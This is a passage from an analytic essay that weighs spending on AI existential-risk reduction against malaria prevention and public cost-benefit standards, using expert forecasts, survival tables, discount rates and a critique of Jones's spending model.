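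Suppose we know only that removing 1% of the risk costs between $1 billion and $100 billion. At $1 billion, AI work does three times as well as in the table of dates and probabilities, but a 1% risk 75 years away is still behind, and so is a 0.1% risk 45 or more years away. At $100 billion, AI work does about 33 times worse than in the table, and no cell is clearly first, not even a 50% chance of catastrophe today. So with tractability this uncertain, we can conclude that a small, distant risk should not come first for a near-termist, but not that a large, close one should.

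Rethink Priorities also uses a tenfold margin to allow for error, but whether ten is enough depends on how wrong the estimates tend to be. Someone who compares many rough estimates and picks the highest will usually pick one that is too high, which is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose, for illustration, that causes typically differ in value by a factor of about three, and that an estimate for AI risk is typically wrong by a factor of ten. In a simple statistical model, an estimated tenfold lead should then shrink to about 1.6-fold. (On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the variation among causes is about 0.5 and the error is 1, so the estimate gets a weight of 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or one fifth, and 10^0.2 is about 1.6.) If the estimate were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.6, the lead would shrink to about sevenfold.

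But uncertainty can also strengthen the case for work on AI risk. If $3 billion is equally likely to remove 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the risk, it removes 0.37% on average, nearly four times the middle figure. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible in expectation should use the average, which even a small chance that the work is very effective can raise substantially. For the same reason, the donor should include the chance that the work makes things worse. If a project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, r is zero on average, and the project isn't justified however likely a catastrophe is.

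Some donors won't judge a gamble by its average outcome when success is unlikely. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* tests for this with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a gamble that might save 1,000. Someone who goes by averages takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. In one of the study's models, a person who takes it only if the chance is at least 3% would not give to any of the existential risk projects considered. That model counts a project as valuable only if it prevents a catastrophe. When the researcher instead gave projects credit for lowering the probability of one, those that were likely to help and unlikely to backfire still did well.

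A commenter on the 2022 comparison doubted that it answered any real question. The commenter argued that ordinary people wouldn't consult a cost-effectiveness table to choose between their own survival and bigger cages for chickens, and that a perfect philosopher would have many other awkward questions to settle, such as what extinction would mean for animals. The contributor replied that he didn't want to move all the money to the top-ranked cause. He wanted to know whether people could honestly tell recruits that future generations make no difference to the ranking, and he thought the numbers were good enough to show that this was very unclear.

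One practical response is to stop ranking causes and divide the money among them. Rethink Priorities has launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and shares them among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. In the accompanying questionnaire, donors still use a slider to set how far the danger from AI should reduce the value of other causes. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement found this baffling, because he thought the model should already take the danger into account.

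Splitting a donation equally between two causes loses little when the causes are close in value. If one is twice as good as the other, an equal split achieves 75% of what the whole gift would achieve at the better cause, and giving everything to the worse cause achieves 50%. If one is ten times as good, the figures are 55% and 10%.

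## What do current forecasts imply when the whole range of dates is counted?

The thresholds above assume a catastrophe would happen on a known date. Nobody knows the date, so a donor has to average over all possible dates. The median that people usually quote from a forecast, the date by which AI is as likely as not to have arrived, can be a poor guide to how much living people stand to lose.

### Four equally likely futures

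Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years, in 30 years, in 60 years, or not within 90. The conditional risk of catastrophe is the same whenever it arrives. On the simple survival model, the loss to today's people divides up like this:

| Arrival in | Chance | Today's people still alive | Remaining life-years per person | Share of expected deaths | Share of expected life-years lost |
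|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 25% | 89% | 35.6 | 47% | 59% |
| 30 years | 25% | 67% | 20.0 | 35% | 33% |
| 60 years | 25% | 33% | 5.0 | 18% | 8% |
| Not within 90 years | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The earliest date has a quarter of the probability but accounts for nearly half of the expected deaths and well over half of the lost years of life. If early AI is also more dangerous than late AI, the earliest date accounts for an even larger share.

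Averaged over all four futures in this forecast, 15.1 years of life per person are at stake. Using only the median date, which is 30 years away, would give 20 years, because it leaves out the chance that AI comes very late or never. In other forecasts, using the median gives too low a figure. If AI has a 25% chance of arriving in 10 years and otherwise never arrives, the median date is "never", which implies that no years are at stake, but the average is 8.9 years per person.

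The expected loss can also change while the median stays the same. Delaying the earliest arrival in the table from 10 years to 20 reduces the expected loss by 14%, and replacing the 60-year arrival with "never" reduces it by 8%. In both cases, AI still has a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years.

The number of life-years at stake, averaged over dates and multiplied by the conditional risk, gives the expected loss from AI in years for the average person alive today. In the base case, $3 billion spent on malaria prevention saves 40 million years of life at $75 each. Removing a hundredth of the AI risk saves as many if the whole risk carries an expected loss of 4 billion years, or 0.48 years for each of today's 8.3 billion people. So AI work breaks even with malaria prevention at an expected loss of about half a year per person and clearly comes first at about five years (4.8 exactly).

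In the four-date example, a 10% conditional risk gives an expected loss of 1.5 years, which makes AI work about three times as good as malaria prevention. The conditional risk would have to be about 32% for AI work to rank clearly first.

### When do forecasters expect it?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at forecasting). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

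The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the forecast's probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is closer to 2057. If we spread the probability evenly between these dates and use UN survival data, an average of about 18 years of life per person is at stake. A donor who looked only at 2050 would get 23 years. Arrivals before 2039, a quarter of those expected this century, account for 43% of the 18 years, and arrivals after 2065 account for 6%.

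These figures are approximate, partly because they combine medians from separate questions. The panel also predicted what its own members would agree on, which isn't quite the same as predicting when AGI will exist. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error related to this kind of question.

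The panel's experts gave a higher probability on a question closer to the definition of transformative AI. The question asked them to rank AI against earlier developments by its effect on society. On average, they gave AI a 24% chance of matching the effect of agriculture by 2040 and an 11% chance of matching that of the rise of humans. These add up to a 35% chance of transformative AI within 14 years, compared with a 20% chance of agreed AGI by 2039. Counting only arrivals before 2040, about 13 years of life per person would then be at stake.

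The other large survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

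But when the survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the answers differ so much. For a near-termist, at least 18 years of life per person are at stake if half the probability is spread evenly over the years before 2042, compared with about 9 if it is spread evenly over the years before 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

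The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects faster progress. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's later update shortened its timelines slightly again. An Automated Coder might speed up the research that leads to transformative AI, but it isn't transformative AI itself.

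These revisions have little effect on the life-years at stake. Moving the arrival of transformative AI from 2030 to mid-2028 would raise the total by less than 4%. The revisions matter more for judging which projects can finish in time.

A small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 shows how much dates depend on definitions. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, although 52% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Only 6% thought superintelligence exists. If AGI already exists, its arrival has killed nobody, so an AGI date should not go straight into the survival tables.

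The next table gives the conditional risk that each forecast requires. It includes a survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety and existential risk communities, taken before a summit in February 2026. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Where a survey gives only a 50% date, both the lower and higher numbers of life-years assume that half the probability is spread evenly until then. The lower number assumes that AI otherwise never arrives, and the higher number assumes that it otherwise arrives immediately afterwards.

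| Forecast | Life-years at stake per person | Conditional risk to match malaria prevention | Conditional risk to come clearly first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders: 50% by 2033 | 21–40 | 1.2–2.3% | 12–23% |
| AI Impacts, all tasks: 50% by 2042 | 19–34 | 1.4–2.6% | 14–26% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: 80% by 2100 | 18 | 2.7% | 27% |
| AI Impacts, all occupations: 50% by 2098 | about 9 | about 5% | over 50% |

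Apart from the question about occupations, the requirements differ by little more than a factor of two, while estimates of the conditional risk differ far more. People who accept any of the first three forecasts therefore disagree about whether AI comes first mostly because they disagree about how dangerous it is and how much money can help.

The slower forecasts may also be too slow. The institute asked its panel to predict the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The median prediction in each of the three groups of respondents, including the general public, was between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

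### How likely do they think a catastrophe is?

Some of the most widely reported estimates are for human extinction alone. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade. Both are overall probabilities, so they already include the chance that dangerous AI doesn't arrive within the decade.

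Other researchers estimated the chance of extinction without giving a date. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, put the chance at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. The interviewers admit that their sample isn't representative, since they found people through their own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

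Some researchers avoid numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Yudkowsky claims that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, but that claim doesn't cover how likely they are to build it.

The large researcher surveys use a broader category. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. In 2023, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

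This question has no deadline, though other respondents got a version limited to the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* correctly notes that a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance over all time. But a near-termist needs to infer the risk over the next few decades from the risk over all time, and that inference isn't valid. All three versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, which helps the near-termist somewhat because it suggests that researchers place much of the risk within the century.

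The sample is another problem. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about a tenth replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round may have been tilted towards alarm. But the report on the latest round says it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws. Results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a Harvard talk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the talk began.

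The 59 AI safety leaders, who also chose to work on the problem, gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a wider range of answers from 50 Nordic researchers and experts polled about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave 60–80%. Some respondents called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and others thought nobody knows enough to give a number.

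The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered something less severe than extinction, an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Its estimates depend on how AI develops. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these probabilities:

| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
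|---|---|---|---|
| slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| rapid (AI matches or beats the best people at cognitive and physical work) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid case, transformative AI arrives within about four years, but half of the 10% risk of catastrophe falls after 2050. A catastrophe can come long after AI arrives, and in that case using the arrival date to calculate the loss overstates it. If all of the 10% risk fell in 2030 and everyone died, the expected loss would be about 4.1 years of life per person. With the risk spread out as the panel expects, the loss is about 2.2 years.

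Forecasts of smaller disasters add little to the case for giving AI risk top priority, even when the probabilities are high. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that another group of more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards. A 10% chance of a million deaths is an expected toll of 100,000, but the expected toll has to be about 67 million for AI work to match malaria prevention in the base case.

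Low forecasts may already assume a strong response. Some of the institute's panellists expected early warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. A commenter on Hanania's article made the same point about optimists who expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Such a forecast does not justify doing less, because the risk is low only if people act. But if others will act anyway, the remaining risk is the right starting point for a donor.

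### Whose own numbers put AI risk first?

We compare these estimates with the two thresholds of 0.48 and 4.8 years of life per person. As in the base case, we assume that $3 billion removes 1% of the risk. For AI researchers and AI safety leaders, we assume that half the risk is spread evenly over the years before the group's median AI date and the rest comes at some later time. The ranges for the Forecasting Research Institute run from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity to one that kills everyone. The other rows assume that everyone dies.

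| Whose estimate | Probability | Expected loss per person, in years | Value compared with malaria prevention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 0.04–0.4 | 0.09–0.9 times | behind or competitive |
| Institute's experts, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 0.2–2.2 | 0.45–4.5 times | competitive |
| AI researchers, lower quartile | 1%, no deadline | 0.2–0.3 | 0.4–0.7 times | competitive |
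| AI researchers, median | 10%, no deadline | 1.9–3.4 | 4–7 times | competitive |
| AI researchers, upper quartile | 25%, no deadline | 4.6–8.4 | 10–17 times | borderline or clearly first |
| Hinton | 10% within ten years | 4.0 | 8 times | competitive |
| AI safety leaders | 25% by 2100 | 5.2–9.9 | 11–21 times | clearly first |
| Gothenburg mathematicians | 60–80% before 2050 | 20–27 | 42–56 times | clearly first |

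Hinton's 10% falls just short of putting AI work clearly first because the table counts years of life. If we count lives instead, his estimate makes AI work about twelve times as good as malaria prevention. His estimate also covers only one decade, and less than three more percentage points of risk in the following decade would be enough to put AI work clearly first in years of life too. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" would be enough by itself if he means at least 12%.

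If we count years of life, AI work would not clearly be the top priority at any date with Nanda's 10% probability of catastrophe, but it would be with Irving's 50%, if the catastrophe came within about 45 years.

A 2% and a 17% chance of extinction have different implications for a near-termist donor, even if they call for very similar policies, as a commenter on Hanania's article thought. With the AI researchers' dates, AI work is about as good as malaria prevention if the risk is 2%, and 7 to 12 times as good if it is 17%.

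Two assumptions favour AI work in this comparison. The first is that every catastrophe is fatal, although the broader questions include futures in which people lose power but stay alive. If only half of the catastrophes are fatal and the others leave living people no worse off, the results for AI safety leaders and the upper quartile of researchers fall by half, and AI work is no longer clearly first for most of the range. The second is the assumed cost of reducing the risk. If removing 1% of the risk costs $30 billion, AI work isn't clearly first using any of the estimates in the table, although it would still rank ahead of malaria prevention using those of the AI safety leaders and the Gothenburg mathematicians.

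For someone almost certain of catastrophe, the value of AI work also depends on whether money removes a fixed share of the risk or lowers the odds (the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of avoiding it). If it lowers the odds by 1% and AI is certain to arrive, AI work is still 11 to 17 times as good as malaria prevention at a 60–80% risk, but slightly worse than malaria prevention at a 99% risk within the next decade.

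So by their own forecasts, most people who work on AI safety have good reason to put AI first for the sake of people alive today, if they accept the base-case price. The typical AI researcher also has reason to prefer AI safety to malaria prevention, but by a margin that could easily disappear. The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has reason to prefer it only if AI progress is rapid and catastrophes tend to kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

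### Is a 1% chance of superintelligence enough?

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues from much weaker premises. He says that humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and that we can't be confident this is more than a decade away. He thinks we should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years. We also can't be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards. He concludes that such a credible near-term risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

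Chappell doesn't say how likely catastrophe would be if superintelligence arrived. If that risk is 10%, a 1% chance of superintelligence means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe within five years. That is about an eighth of the probability at which AI work would match malaria prevention in lives saved. At 0.1%, AI work would be 0.09 times as good as malaria prevention in years of life saved. Even if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, a 1% chance of it would leave AI work slightly behind malaria prevention on that measure.

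This doesn't refute him. He says in a footnote that he is answering people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, and that the right response needs further discussion. A risk can deserve research and precautions without being the best use of an additional charitable dollar.

His 1% is also a minimum, and it covers only five years. A commenter who defended the argument supposed that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within a century. Spread evenly, that would be 2.5% per decade, but to be cautious he assumed only 0.5% for the next decade. With a 10% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives, the next decade alone makes AI work 0.04 times as good as malaria prevention. Counting the whole century, with the other 24.5% spread over the remaining ninety years, makes the case about thirteen times stronger, but AI work is still only about half as good as malaria prevention.

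The main critic in the discussion rejected even the 1%, arguing that any given decade has a far lower chance of producing superintelligence, that current language models lack abilities it would need, and that fast early progress proves little. In 1843, Ada Lovelace was already warning against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do, and the first general-purpose digital computer came a hundred years later. Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely in a decade that has just seen surprising progress and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. He thought Lovelace's contemporaries could reasonably have given continued rapid progress a 1% chance, while being 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle.

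Current forecasts support Chappell on this point. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give agreed AGI a 20% chance by 2039. Superintelligence is a higher bar, but it would be odd to accept that forecast and still be nearly certain that superintelligence is far off. Another participant objected that such claims can't be tested, because an uneventful decade would fit a 2% chance as well as a 0.002% chance. That objection is fair for a single forecast, but a donor still has to act on some probability, and 0.002% is also a guess.

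The critic's objection about money is harder to answer. He thought AI risk was no longer neglected and that most safety research had no measurable effect, because nobody could study a technology that didn't exist. Chappell said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment.

### What if progress slows?

In his 2022 reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill warned that a ten-year slowdown could drive away people recruited by fear of near-term AI and damage their recruiters' reputation. He argued more generally that a movement should promote its goals instead of one means to them. For example, people told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which does not reduce the number of animals on farms.

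So far, forecasts have mostly shifted toward faster AI progress. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence moved 17 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and superforecasters raised theirs more than experts did.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague moved their dates later during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. FutureSearch (2026), which tracks individual forecasters, attributes the second change to rapid progress at Anthropic. Tracking individuals avoids a problem with survey averages, which can change simply because different people answered. But four of the ten years MacAskill had in mind have passed, and these forecasts reversed twice in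 eighteen months and could reverse again.

How much a slowdown should matter to a near-termist depends on how large a risk of catastrophe persuaded them to work on AI. At a 20% risk, moving the date from 10 years away to 30 lowers the value of AI work from about 15 times that of malaria prevention to about 8 times. AI work is then no longer clearly the best option, but there is still a strong reason to stay in it. At a 2% risk, the same delay lowers the value from 1.5 times to 0.8 times, so malaria prevention becomes the better option. MacAskill's warning therefore applies most to people who took up AI work because they thought a small risk was enough to justify it.

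As the years pass, the presentist case for working on AI risk weakens only if the expected wait for AI grows or the danger shrinks. If AI is still 10 years off in 2036, and just as dangerous, a presentist will have as much reason to work on it then as now, because the people who count will be those alive in 2036, including the children born since. Recruits might still lose heart after a decade of failed predictions, and a movement that had told them a catastrophe would come by a particular year would struggle to explain why they should stay.

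## Does the case for public spending survive where the case for top priority fails?

A government deciding whether to spend tax money on AI safety usually applies an easier test than a donor does. It asks whether the benefits to its own citizens exceed the cost, even if the same money could save more people abroad. Much smaller and more distant risks can meet this "worth funding" standard.

### The value of a statistical life

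Governments value safety measures by what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

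GiveWell's $4,500, by contrast, is what it costs to save someone.

### The threshold for one country

The break-even formula needs only two changes. The value of a statistical life replaces the malaria charity's cost per life, and the country's citizens replace the world's population. For 340 million Americans at $10 million each, with $3 billion removing 1% of the risk, the break-even probability for a catastrophe today is

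p* = $3 billion / (0.01 × $10 million × 340 million) ≈ 0.009%

That threshold is about 94 times lower than the 0.83% a donor needs to match malaria prevention. The government values each life at about 2,200 times as much money but counts only one twenty-fourth as many people. If only a tenth of today's citizens are still alive when the catastrophe comes, the government's threshold rises to 0.09% and the donor's to 8.3%.

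If removing 1% of the risk costs $30 billion, the government's threshold for a catastrophe today is also 0.09%. At Lewis's figure of $100 billion, the threshold is 0.3%. Lewis's 1% risk could therefore justify public spending in the United States, even though it is far too low to make AI work competitive with malaria nets.

The result depends on the country's population. If a nation of 5 million people values each life at $10 million and pays the $3 billion alone, the spending is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is at least 0.6%, which is almost as high as the donor's threshold.

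### Discounting

So far the date has mattered only because people die of other causes first. But governments, like GiveWell, discount later benefits, partly because they could invest the money in the meantime and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. At 2% a year, a benefit 45 years away counts for 1/1.02⁴⁵, or about 41% of its full value. At 7% it counts for less than 5%.

According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses discount rates of 2% and 3%, and the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to use 3% and 7%. The table applies these rates to the American threshold, but the US figures are approximate because they are based on the world's survival shares.

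| Catastrophe in | No discounting | 2% a year | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.009% | 0.009% | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| 30 years | 0.013% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 45 years | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 60 years | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 75 years | 0.08% | 0.35% | 0.7% | 13% |

At a discount rate of 2% or 3%, a 1% risk of catastrophe justifies the spending at every date in the table. At 7%, it does so only if the catastrophe would come within about 50 years. The choice of rate therefore hardly matters to someone who expects AI within a decade, but it can determine whether the spending is justified for someone who expects AI in 75 years.

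Economic growth offsets some of this, because richer people will pay more for safety. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* estimates that a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by 0.5% to 1%. If incomes grow by 2% a year, that growth would offset between half and all of a 2% discount rate.

The programme passes this test at the base-case cost even if the risk is rather low. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress forecast puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% by 2100, with half of that risk by 2050. If the catastrophe kills only a tenth of people, both in the United States and elsewhere, the benefits to Americans alive today are still about ten times the cost at a 2% discount rate. If removing 1% of the risk costs $30 billion instead, the programme roughly breaks even.

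### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes without special concern for future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risk over the next century, they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

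They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they claim, lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, so their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

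These inputs are deliberately cautious. The authors think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect. With that figure, the Department of Transportation's main value and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the assumption that the measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, the authors ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but it is a judgement with no data behind it. The answer also changes if the government values years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, which US researchers often cite but the authors consider outdated, the benefit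 is half that, and the measures as a whole are worth their cost only if they lower the risk by at least about 0.2 percentage points.

AI also accounts for very little of the money. Most of it goes to preventing pandemics, and the authors allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their most cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the spending would need to remove about 1/700 of that risk to break even.

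### Jones's model of a selfish decision-maker

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a person who cares only about their own lifetime. This person earns y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. A single risk of extinction, δ(x), comes at the end of a period of T years, and the person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

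u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, V is the value of the life that follows if there is no catastrophe, and β discounts V by 1% a year.

In the model's main case, the risk is 1% after ten years. Spending can at most halve it, and spending an entire year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. With a life valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption, the best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years.

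Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Hardly any results fell between zero and 1%, so modest changes in the assumptions can move the best level of spending from zero to a very large amount.

Spending falls to zero when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar's benefit. Jones writes this condition approximately as

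ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and the best level of spending would be zero.

But the T in this condition appears to be a mistake. If people would pay 0.6 years' GDP to be rid of a danger, and a year's GDP removes half of it, they spend one year's GDP on a benefit worth 0.3 years' GDP. Spreading the payment over more years doesn't change that. The main result has the same problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of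 life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of life tenfold relative to the spending.

The next table shows where spending falls to zero when one input changes at a time and the model is solved without the approximation. The last column measures both income and the value of life in years.

| Input | Main case | Spending is zero, model as written | Spending is zero, both in years |
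|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending | 1% | below 0.24% | below 2.4% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | below 12% | at any share |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | below 15% | below 81% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | below $2.4 million | below $24 million |

With this correction, no spending is justified in the main case, and a rough calculation suggests that some spending would be justified in fewer than a quarter of the simulations. The claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases therefore doesn't follow from these inputs.

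That reflects the assumed price more than the risk from AI. In the main case, removing the first 1% of the risk costs about 3% of a year's GDP, or some $830 billion for the United States. This is nearly 300 times the $3 billion in the base case, and it accounts for most of the difference between the thresholds of 2.4% and 0.009%.

In slides from August 2025, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion. At $10 million per life and without discounting, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered every American's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, or 3% of a 1% risk. Many people would find that plausible, though the spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as in the main case of his model.

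Other economists get large estimates by leaving out the price of safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that at risks of around 1%, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. But their comparison assumes that this sacrifice removes the danger completely, so it measures how much safety would be worth without estimating how much of it anyone can buy.

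### What the discussants disputed

Jones supports his figures by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, on a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found the comparison thought-provoking but pointed out that Covid was clearly killing people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also questioned whether a country can choose its safety spending separately from how fast it develops AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both.

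He also compared AI risk with climate change. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing or limiting climate change, although the probabilities are easier to predict and the harms more concrete than for AI risk.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, used asteroid spending to test whether governments apply the value of a statistical life to extinction. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 12 in a million. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of her $7.5 million benchmark. If the government used the $0.75 million value for AI risk, its threshold for a catastrophe today would rise from 0.009% to about 0.12%.

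She offers two possible reasons for the low figure. People may not regard extinction as equal to the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find it hard to judge very small risks and so put little pressure on politicians. Neither reason shows that the spending would be a bad investment for the people it protects.

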